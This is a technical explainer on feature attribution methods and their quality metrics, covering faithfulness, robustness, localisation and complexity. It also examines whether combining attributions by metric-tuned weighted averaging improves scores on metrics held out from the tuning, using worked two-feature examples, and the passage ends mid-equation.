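# Do improvements on one explanation quality metric carry over to others? The case of feature attributions

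## What is a feature attribution, and how is its quality scored?

A feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. People use attributions because many of the models they want to understand are deep neural networks, whose millions of learned parameters nobody can interpret directly.

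The true scores are usually unknown, so researchers judge attributions with quality metrics, which are formulas that score an attribution without needing the right answer. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed the literature on evaluating explanations of all kinds and sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Some methods now adjust an attribution until it scores well on a chosen metric. The adjusted attribution may be a better explanation, or it may only score better on that metric. The obvious way to tell is to check it on other metrics that were not used in the adjustment.

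### Where the scores come from

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "bird". An attribution gives every pixel a score, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the photograph, perhaps bright on the beak and dark on the branch. For text, an attribution gives each word a score. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, gives the example of a multiple-choice question that a model answers with "Forest". The words with the highest scores are the candidate reasons for that answer.

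Gradient methods compute the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes. SmoothGrad refines this by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients by accumulating them along a path from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real one.

Perturbation methods hide or alter features and measure how the output changes. Occlusion does this one feature or patch at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the coefficients of that linear model as the scores.

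Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, come from cooperative game theory. The features are players, the prediction is the payoff, and a feature's score is the amount it adds on joining a group of other features, averaged over all possible groups:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

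Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM apply to image networks. They take the maps of detected patterns in a late layer, weight each by its influence on the predicted class, and add them into one coarse heatmap.

These methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being mistaken, even on a model small enough to work out by hand. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 3)$, the output is 3 and the gradient is $(3, 1)$. If zero stands for an absent feature, occlusion gives $(3, 3)$, because removing either feature reduces the output to 0. The Shapley values are then $(1.5, 1.5)$, because neither feature adds anything alone and the two split the output equally.

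The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of this disagreement to five choices that users rarely see: how the method defines an absent feature, which reference input it compares against, which path it follows, which altered inputs it counts as nearby, and which rule it uses to pass credit back through a network's layers. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. The disagreement is also large. The survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

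### Why there is no answer key

An attribution is supposed to match what the model did, but anyone who already knew that in detail would not need the attribution. Inspecting the heatmap can't establish whether it is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with two competing heatmaps for one picture of a bird. If a heatmap highlights the background, the model may really rely on the background, or it may rely on the bird and the heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bird is ambiguous too, because the model may rely on something else while the heatmap wrongly highlights the bird.

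So the metrics test what should follow if an attribution is good. Faithfulness metrics measure how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does. If a feature mattered, changing it should change the output. Robustness metrics measure how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. If two inputs are nearly identical and the model processes them similarly, their explanations should be nearly identical too.

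### Faithfulness metrics

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) introduced infidelity. To measure it, an evaluator subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input $x$ and compares the output change that the attribution $\phi(x)$ predicts with the actual change in the output of the model $f$.

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

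Lower is better, and zero means the attribution predicted every change in the output exactly. The formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so it needs scores per unit of the feature. In the small example, dividing by the input values turns occlusion's $(3, 3)$ into $(3, 1)$ and the Shapley values into $(1.5, 0.5)$.

The choice of perturbation $I$ can determine which attribution scores as more faithful. If the evaluator sets one randomly chosen feature to zero, the output falls by 3 whichever feature is chosen, as the gradient predicts, so the gradient's infidelity is 0. If the evaluator sets both features to zero together, the output still falls by 3 but the gradient predicts a fall of 6, so its infidelity is 9. The Shapley scores have an infidelity of 2.25 for the single removals and 0 for the joint one. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the gradient, occlusion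 and Shapley values each minimise infidelity under a different perturbation (for the gradient, a vanishingly small change to a single feature). A report of lower infidelity therefore means little unless it also states the perturbation.

Faithfulness correlation uses the same two quantities and asks less of them. In the version of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, the evaluator fixes a subset size, samples subsets $S$ of that size, sets their features to a baseline value, and correlates the summed scores with the drop in output:

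$$\mathrm{FCOR} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x_{S\to \text{baseline}})\Big)$$

A higher correlation is better. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. In the two-feature example, the same multiplication raises the gradient's infidelity under single removals from 0 to 729. The two metrics can therefore disagree because of scale alone, even though they have the same purpose and are computed from mostly the same quantities.

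DeYoung and colleagues use two metrics for text. Let $r$ be the top-scoring words, $x\setminus r$ the text without them, and $f_j$ the model's probability for the class $j$ it originally predicted.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words that mattered should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should support nearly the same prediction. To avoid an arbitrary cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

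Other researchers use the same metric names for different formulas. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) counts only whether the predicted label flips. If a deletion lowers the model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer from 0.99 to 0.60, it scores 0.39 under the original definition of comprehensiveness and 0 under the label-flip version.

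The image counterpart is a deletion-style test, in which an evaluator removes pixels in steps, most relevant first, and tracks the model's accuracy. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall quickly, but it should stay high for many steps when the least relevant pixels are removed first.

Evaluators have to fill the holes with something, and their choice matters a lot. A flat patch makes an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. Some evaluators respond by retraining the model on images with holes, but the holes can leak the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the object is on either the left or the right of the picture. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest leaves a hole on the object's side, so the retrained model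 can infer the answer from the hole's position. The leak is also large on real data. In their experiment on a standard set of small photographs, a network trained only on the shapes of the removed regions reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where missing pixels are adjacent, the evaluator solves for their values together. ROAD also adds a little random noise to keep a model from learning to spot the interpolation. It skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. With a fixed filling value, one variant of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but first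 when the least relevant were removed first. With ROAD's filling, the four variants ranked the same in both orders.

### Localisation, complexity and the randomisation check

Localisation measures whether the scores fall where a person would expect them. For an image with a marked region $G$, such as a box around the bird, a simple measure for non-negative scores is the share of the total score inside $G$, $\sum_{i \in G}\phi_i / \sum_i \phi_i$. For text, DeYoung and colleagues compare the top-scoring words with the words that human annotators highlighted as evidence. They measure the overlap (the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either) and the area under a precision–recall curve, which is high when the highlighted words rank near the top.

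This measures agreement with people, but the model may have relied on something else. DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation *plausible* if people agree with it and *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on. In their test on film reviews, the model's attention weights matched the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on the precision–recall measure), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

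Complexity metrics favour short explanations, on the premise that people can absorb only so much. Bhatt and colleagues turn the scores into fractions of the total and take the entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad \text{complexity} = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Complexity ranges from 0, when an attribution puts everything on one feature, to $\ln d$, when it spreads its scores evenly over all $d$ features. The formula does not depend on how the model uses the features, so an attribution that puts everything on one irrelevant pixel still gets the best possible score.

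The randomisation check tests whether an attribution depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it with a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the learned weights changes the explanation. In the full test, an evaluator replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and measures the distance between the attributions before and after. A large change is good. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, had done well on other metrics but then turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

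One weakness of the check is that its outcome depends on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on tasks built to remove the confounding factors.

### Robustness, and the attribution that never changes

The two basic robustness metrics measure how far an attribution moves when small noise $\varepsilon$ hits the input. Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, takes the worst case within a radius $\delta$, and average sensitivity, from Bhatt and colleagues, takes the mean:

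$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\delta}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x+\varepsilon)\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x+\varepsilon)\rVert$$

Lower is better for both. The average is easier to estimate from random samples, and a few freak neighbours do less to distort it.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that such metrics assume the model behaves the same way on both inputs. It may not. In a small network they trained, some slightly shifted points kept their predicted class while their internal representations came to resemble those of the other class, and a faithful explanation ought to change there. Their relative stability metrics divide the percentage change in the attribution by a change in something else. In relative input stability, that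 something is the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert (\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert (x-x')/x\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum runs over neighbours $x'$ with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability divides by the change in the network's internal representation, and relative output stability divides by the change in its raw output. High values mean instability in all three metrics. On three tabular datasets, SmoothGrad was on average the most stable of seven methods by the representation and output metrics. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites another way to meet the objection, a definition of stability that counts only variations in *unimportant* features.

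An attribution that gives every feature the same score, for every input and every model, has a sensitivity of exactly 0, the best possible value, but carries no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a "vacuous constant explanation" is the optimum for sensitivity. The gradient of $x_1x_2$, which is $(x_2, x_1)$, shifts by the same distance as the input, so its maximum sensitivity over input shifts of up to $\delta$ is $\delta$. Robustness alone therefore ranks the constant attribution above this gradient, even though the gradient perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. Relative stability has the same problem, because its numerator is also zero for a constant attribution.

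| Metric | Property | Better when | Value for one constant, non-zero score everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average and maximum sensitivity | Robustness | Lower | 0, the best possible |
| Relative stability | Robustness | Lower | 0, the best possible |
| Infidelity | Faithfulness | Lower | Depends on the constant; near 0, almost all of the output change stays unpredicted |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | Higher | Undefined, since all subsets of one size have the same sum |
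| Comprehensiveness | Faithfulness | Higher | That of a random order |
| Sufficiency | Faithfulness | Lower | That of a random order |
| Deletion, most relevant first | Faithfulness | Accuracy falls faster | That of a random order |
| Localisation (share of score) | Agreement with marked evidence | Higher | The marked region's share of the input |
| Entropy | Complexity | Lower | $\ln d$, the worst possible |
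| Randomisation check | Dependence on the model | Attribution changes more | No change, a clear failure |

An attribution that stays steady across inputs can still be accurate. For a linear model, the gradient is the same at every input and is exactly right. Problems arise when someone pursues robustness alone, which is why Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, advise maximising it only subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

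### What a gain might generalise to

A tuned metric is one used to choose an attribution, or the weights in a mixture of several. A held-out metric is used only to judge the result. Researchers can easily tune on a metric without noticing. If the objective adds infidelity to average sensitivity, both are tuned metrics. A researcher who tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best deletion curve has tuned on deletion, whatever the stated objective was.

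To say that a gain "generalises" can then mean at least four things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that an improvement on a metric holds on fresh random samples of the same metric. Infidelity, for example, is an average over perturbations, and in practice an evaluator tunes on a finite batch of them, so the gain might be a fluke of that batch. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for weighted averages of attributions, the gap to the best possible weights shrinks as the number of samples grows. The paper's phrase "unseen metric evaluations" refers to new samples of the metric used for tuning, not to other metrics.

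A gain on one metric may also carry over to another metric of the same property. For example, tuning on infidelity may raise faithfulness correlation, and tuning on average sensitivity may lower maximum sensitivity. The $x_1x_2$ example suggests that this carryover is not automatic, since changing only the perturbation, not the metric's formula, reversed the ranking of two attributions.

The claim that improvements carry over is stronger when the two metrics measure different properties. Tuning for robustness might improve faithfulness if the instability it removes was noise unrelated to the model. But an attribution that is the same for every input is robust without being faithful, so anyone arguing for this kind of transfer has to explain why tuning wouldn't lead to one.

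Finally, a gain may show up in an outcome outside the metrics, such as a person's success at predicting what the model will do next, or agreement with a known answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct heatmap had to highlight that object. Subhash and colleagues use "property" for what most papers call a metric, and reserve "evaluation metric" for how well an explanation helps its user. The user's success matters more here than the user's approval because, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, people tend to trust a prediction more readily once it comes with an explanation, often without looking closely at the explanation.

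## How can several attributions be combined to do better on a chosen metric?

The simplest way to combine several attributions of one prediction is to average them. A plain average doesn't use any metric, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods. Tuning the weights is useful only if the tuned weights beat equal ones.

### Averaging without a metric

In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) average the attributions from several methods. They borrowed the idea from machine learning, where averaging the predictions of several models often reduces the error. They first rescale each attribution so that its scores sum to one, since otherwise the method with the largest numbers would dominate. Then they take the mean, $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \phi^i$, where $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ are the rescaled attributions from $k$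 methods.

Their argument supposes that a true explanation $\phi^*$ exists, although nobody knows it. The error of the average is then

$$\lVert\bar\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i\lVert\phi^i-\phi^*\rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i\lVert\phi^i-\bar\phi\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the typical error of a single method, and the second is the spread of the methods around their average. The spread can't be negative, so the average is at least as close to the truth as a typical method. This is a weak guarantee, because the equation holds for any vector in place of $\phi^*$, including a badly wrong explanation. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that all the methods share.

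Rieger and Hansen also propose a variance-weighted average, which divides each feature's mean score by the sum of a constant and the standard deviation of the feature's scores across methods. Features on which the methods disagree lose importance. Suppose two methods give $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.4)$, and the constant is 0.2. The plain average is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ and the variance-weighted one is $(3, 0.5, 0.5)$, so the first feature's score rises from three times each of the others to six times. Every method still counts equally, because the weights apply only to features.

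They tested both averages by removing segments of an image, most relevant first, and measuring how far the output fell. On ResNet101, a standard image network, the plain average scored 81.1 and the variance-weighted one 81.2, while the best single method scored 77.8 (higher is better).

An average can also be worse than every attribution in it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has the best possible complexity, 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the worst possible for two features, $\ln 2$.

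*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) still uses a plain average to combine explanations from three different models, partly because positive and negative scores cancel out. Features therefore count for less when the explanations disagree about the direction of their influence.

### Letting a metric choose the weights

Equal weights make sense if the methods are about equally good. If they aren't, a weighted average may do better:

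$$\phi^\omega = \sum_{i=1}^k \omega_i\phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i\omega_i = 1$$

The weights must then be chosen. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a paper on whether different groups of people get equally stable explanations, leaves open whether the user or an optimiser chooses them.

In an early attempt to optimise the weights, Bhatt and colleagues mix two attributions and look for the weight that minimises average sensitivity. By the triangle inequality, the mixture is no more sensitive than the weighted mean of its two members' sensitivities. Bhatt and colleagues also argue that the best weights are 0 and 1, which would mean keeping the less sensitive method and discarding the other, but this is not true in general. If noise raises a feature's score by 0.1 in one attribution and lowers it by 0.1 in the other, equal weights cancel the change.

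Another approach is to grade each method separately and give the better ones more weight. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) grades LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor on complexity, faithfulness and stability. A decision procedure such as TOPSIS turns each method's three grades into one weight. TOPSIS does this by measuring the method's distance from an imaginary ideal with the best observed value on every metric, and from an imaginary worst case. The weight determines how much the method's ranking of the features counts in a merged ranking. The main goal is only that the merged ranking should not come last on any metric. The paper evaluates the merged ranking on the same three metrics that set the weights, so all three are tuned metrics.

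*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies similar reasoning within one method, giving larger weights to the reference inputs that rank best.

Scoring attributions individually does not show how their errors combine. Two mediocre attributions with opposite errors can make a better mixture than two good ones with the same error. Decker and colleagues therefore optimise the mixture's score, separately for each prediction.

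### Metrics that average a squared error

Their method works for what they call generalized L2 metrics, which have the form

$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\gamma_1\phi - \gamma_2\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is a matrix that extracts some quantity from the attribution, such as the total score of one image region, and $\gamma_2$ is the value that quantity should have. Both $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ may be random. The metric is the mean squared difference between the extracted quantity and $\gamma_2$, so lower is better.

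Infidelity already has this form, with $\gamma_1 = I^T$ and $\gamma_2 = f(x) - f(x-I)$. In their experiments, Decker and colleagues replace a random fifth of the image with a blurred copy. The first quantity is then the sum of the scores in that region, and the second is the drop in the model's output.

Average sensitivity takes a little more work. The attribution itself is the extracted quantity, so $\gamma_1$ is the identity matrix, and the target $\gamma_2$ is the attribution at a slightly noisy input, $\phi(x+\varepsilon)$. Decker and colleagues square the distance, which the usual definition doesn't. There is also a complication: the target is itself a mixture, so it moves when the weights move. This turns out to be harmless, because the change in the mixture is just the weighted sum of the changes in its members:

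$$\phi^\omega(x) - \phi^\omega(x+\varepsilon) = \sum_i \omega_i\big(\phi^i(x) - \phi^i(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

Some familiar metrics fall outside the class. Maximum sensitivity uses a worst case instead of a mean, and faithfulness correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, whereas a squared error does.

Decker and colleagues also write localisation, complexity and the randomisation check in this notation. Localisation fits well, for instance as the sum of squared scores outside the marked region. The fit is more doubtful for the other two. In the randomisation check a large change is good, so the squared distance gets a minus sign and the minimisation is no longer convex. Their complexity measure caps each score at a threshold, so $\gamma_1$ depends on the attribution being evaluated. A solver for the standard problem can't handle either as it stands.

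### Why the best weights are easy to find

For metrics that do fit, the key step uses the fact that the weights sum to one. The target can then go inside the sum:

$$\gamma_1\phi^\omega - \gamma_2 = \sum_i\omega_i\big(\gamma_1\phi^i - \gamma_2\big) = \Gamma\omega$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $\Gamma$ is the error that method $i$ makes on its own, and the mixture's error is the weighted sum of these columns. For average sensitivity, the columns are the members' changes under noise. Squaring and averaging gives

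$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^\omega) = \omega^T M\omega, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma^T\Gamma\big]$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the methods' scores on the metric, and grading the methods separately uses only these entries. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two methods tend to err in the same direction and negative if their errors tend to cancel.

Minimising $\omega^TM\omega$ over non-negative weights that sum to one is a quadratic programme, meaning a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The objective is an average of squares, so it can't be negative for any $\omega$, which makes the problem convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, though more than one set of weights may reach it. The size of the problem doesn't depend on the size of the image, because $M$ has one row and one column per method, so seven methods give a 7 × 7 matrix.

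A case with two features shows all the parts. Both features have the value 1, and removing one means setting it to 0. One method gives the attribution $(1, 0)$ and the other $(0, 1)$. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the mixture is $(w, 1-w)$. Suppose that removing the first feature alone lowers the model's output by 0.8, removing the second alone lowers it by 0.2, and the evaluator tries each removal half the time. The infidelity is

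$$\tfrac12(w-0.8)^2 + \tfrac12\big((1-w)-0.2\big)^2 = (w-0.8)^2$$

The plain average, $w = 0.5$, scores 0.09. The best weight is 0.8, which scores 0. In matrix form,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & -0.16\\ -0.16 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and the negative off-diagonal entry shows that the two methods' errors cancel. A rule that looked only at the diagonal would miss this. Weights inversely proportional to the two scores, for example, would give $w \approx 0.94$ and an infidelity of about 0.02.

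The first method alone scores 0.04, which is better than the plain average's 0.09, so averaging can be worse than using the best method. Optimal weights do at least as well as both on the exact metric they are tuned for, because the solver's options include putting all the weight on the best method and weighting every method equally.

The mixture can only be as good as its ingredients allow. Without the restriction to mixtures, Yeh and colleagues derived the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. It amounts to a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations:

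$$\phi^{\text{best}} = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^T]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

In the example this is $(0.8, 0.2)$, which happens to be a mixture of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the two removals lowered the output by 0.9 and 0.3 instead, it would be $(0.9, 0.3)$. No mixture could equal that, because the scores in every mixture sum to 1. The best mixture would still be $(0.8, 0.2)$, with an infidelity of 0.01.

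### Three tuned versions

Decker and colleagues tune the weights in three ways. One version minimises average sensitivity, another minimises infidelity, and the default minimises the sum of the two. The sum is no harder to minimise, because adding two quadratic forms only means adding their matrices:

$$\mathcal{Q}_1(\phi^\omega) + \mathcal{Q}_2(\phi^\omega) = \omega^T(M_1+M_2)\,\omega$$

A user could also multiply each matrix by a weight reflecting its priority. Some rescaling is unavoidable in practice because infidelity is in squared units of model output and sensitivity is in squared units of attribution score, so the metric with the larger values would otherwise dominate the result. Decker and colleagues divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This convention is sensible, but it still sets how much infidelity counts as equal to one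 unit of sensitivity, and that amount differs from one prediction to the next.

Before the attributions are mixed, each score's absolute value is divided by the largest one, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. This makes the methods comparable but discards the signs, so the scores no longer show whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

The versions differ a lot in computing time. With seven methods on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet101, tuning to infidelity took 0.75 seconds per prediction and tuning to sensitivity took 7.54. Sensitivity is probably slower because it requires recomputing all seven attributions on each noisy image, while infidelity requires only the model's output on each altered image.

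Across 500 images, the resulting weights for most methods covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and the methods that received more weight differed between networks. Some of this variation seems to depend on the content of the image. Decker and colleagues mixed six variants of LIME, which differed in how they divided up the image and how strongly they favoured explanations with few non-zero scores. The default version gave the sparser variants more weight when the object filled less than 20 per cent of the picture than when it filled more than 60 per cent.

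The solver optimizes only the chosen metric, though. If one candidate is the constant attribution, the version tuned to sensitivity can reach a perfect score by giving it all the weight. Decker and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a weakness shared by the candidates can carry through to the mixture, and they recommend a diverse set. Diversity would not help here, since a single constant candidate is enough to produce the perfect score.

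### Where the improvement comes from

Their first theorem splits the score of a mixture into two parts:

$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i\omega_i\,\mathcal{Q}(\phi^i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\omega_i\lVert\gamma_1(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first part is the weighted mean of the members' scores. The second is a diversity term, which measures how much the members differ from the mixture in the quantities the metric extracts. This term can't be negative, so a mixture always scores at least as well as the weighted mean of its members.

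Rieger and Hansen's equation is the same identity with equal weights and the unknown true explanation as the target. Both go back to a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby on averaging neural networks, the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Write $r_i = \gamma_1\phi^i-\gamma_2$ for the error of method $i$ and $r = \sum_i\omega_ir_i$ for the error of the mixture. Then

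$$\sum_i\omega_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 + \sum_i\omega_i\lVert r_i-r\rVert^2 + 2\,r^T\sum_i\omega_i(r_i-r)$$

The last sum is zero because $r$ is the weighted mean of the $r_i$. Since $r_i - r = \gamma_1(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)$, rearranging and averaging gives the theorem. For sensitivity, where the target changes with the weights, the same proof works if $r_i$ stands for the change in method $i$ under noise. The diversity term then measures how differently the methods change under noise, so two methods with very different heatmaps contribute nothing to it if noise shifts them identically.

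In the two-feature example, the members score 0.04 and 0.64, and the diversity term works out as $w(1-w)$:

| Weight $w$ on $(1,0)$ | Weighted mean of members' scores | Diversity term | Infidelity of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

At the best weight, the theorem gives $0.16 - 0.16 = 0$, as expected. The plain average has the most diversity but gives too much weight to the weaker method. Tuning finds the best compromise between the two terms. The values $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are specific to one metric, so both terms can change when the metric does.

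The exact split relies on using squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives counterparts for some other losses, but the form of the diversity term differs for each.

### How many samples the weights need

The matrix $M$ is an expectation over random perturbations, and nobody can compute it exactly for a real network. Decker and colleagues estimate it from $m = 50$ samples. The estimated weights $\hat\omega$ are therefore the best for those 50 samples and perhaps not for the metric as a whole. Their second theorem limits the damage. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

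$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_{\omega}\mathcal{Q}(\phi^\omega) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is now the accepted risk of failure, the logarithm is natural, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the metric.

Both terms on the left are values of the same $\mathcal{Q}$, so the theorem applies only to fresh samples of the tuned metric. Even switching infidelity from blurred patches to black ones gives a different metric, which the theorem doesn't cover.

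Quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound. Adding candidate methods raises it only slightly, because their number, $k$, appears only inside the logarithm. For example, going from 7 methods to 14 raises the bound by about 4 per cent.

Its actual value at $m = 50$ is another matter. Let $c_2$ be the largest squared error that any single method can make on any sample. The proof sets $C$ to the larger of two quantities, one of which is $5c_2$, so $C$ is at least $5c_2$. With $k = 7$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\log 2240 \approx 7.71$, and the bound is at least

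$$5c_2\sqrt{\frac{4\times7.71}{50}} \approx 3.9\,c_2$$

But no mixture can have an error above $c_2$, because its error is at most the weighted mean of its members' errors. The bound on the shortfall is about four times the largest shortfall possible, so even weights picked at random would satisfy it. For the bound to fall below $c_2$, $m$ must exceed $25\times4\times7.71$, or about 770, and more if the other quantity in $C$ is larger.

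Fifty samples may still be enough, because worst-case bounds of this kind are often very loose and there are only seven weights to estimate. A direct check on fresh samples is better evidence. Decker and colleagues re-measured infidelity on ResNet18 with 200 new perturbations per image, and the mixture tuned to infidelity scored 2.595, against 2.928 for the plain average.

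## When should a gain on one metric be expected to reach another?

Testing the tuned weights on fresh perturbations checks whether they overfit the 50 random samples, but not whether they score well on this metric and badly on others.

### Two kinds of overfitting

In the variant of the two-feature example where removing the first feature lowers the output by 0.9 and removing the second lowers it by 0.3, the infidelity of the mixture $(w, 1-w)$ is $\tfrac12(w-0.9)^2 + \tfrac12(w-0.7)^2$, and the best weight is 0.8. An evaluator who draws only three removals may happen to remove the first feature every time. A weight of 0.9 then looks best, with an apparent infidelity of 0, but its true infidelity is 0.02, twice that of 0.8.

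This is overfitting to the samples, and using more samples fixes it. Holding out some perturbations for validation, as people routinely do when training a model, also guards against it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, say they know of no implementation of LIME that does this.

With enough draws, the chosen weight settles at 0.8. But that weight is best only when the evaluator removes one feature at a time by setting it to 0. If another reasonable metric has a different best weight, more draws won't bring the two closer. This is overfitting to the metric, and the evaluator can detect it only with a held-out metric.

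### The same mixture under a second metric

Go back to the original example, where the two removals lower the output by 0.8 and 0.2. Think of the features as two grey pixels of brightness 1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 2 (white). The first metric blackens one pixel at a time. A second evaluator whitens one pixel at a time instead. Suppose that whitening the first pixel raises the output by $b$ and whitening the second raises it by $1-b$. The mixture predicts rises of $w$ and $1-w$, so its infidelity on the second metric is

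$$\tfrac12(w-b)^2 + \tfrac12\big((1-w)-(1-b)\big)^2 = (w-b)^2$$

Tuning on the first metric moves the weight from 0.5, the plain average, to 0.8. If $b = 0.7$, the second score improves from 0.04 to 0.01. If $b = 0.6$, it improves from 0.01 to 0 as the weight reaches 0.6, then worsens to 0.04. If $b = 0.4$, it worsens throughout, from 0.01 to 0.16.

For a linear model, whitening a pixel has exactly the opposite effect of blackening it, so $b$ would be 0.8 and the whole gain would carry over. Any gap between $b$ and 0.8 comes from the model's nonlinearity. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that eight common methods, including LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model to the network around the input, and differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. However well such an explanation fits one set of altered inputs,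 there is another set on which its largest error is at least the distance between the network and the closest simple model. When that distance is zero, as it is for the linear model here, the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. It also proves only that such a set exists, and the set may be one that no evaluator would use.

### Small steps and full steps

The same analysis works for any number of methods. Let $\omega_0$ be the equal weights, $\hat\omega$ the tuned weights and $d = \hat\omega - \omega_0$ the step between them. Let $M_B$ be the matrix of a held-out metric $\mathcal{Q}_B$. After a fraction $t$ of the step, the held-out score is

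$$\mathcal{Q}_B(\omega_0 + td) = \mathcal{Q}_B(\omega_0) + 2t\,\omega_0^TM_Bd + t^2\,d^TM_Bd$$

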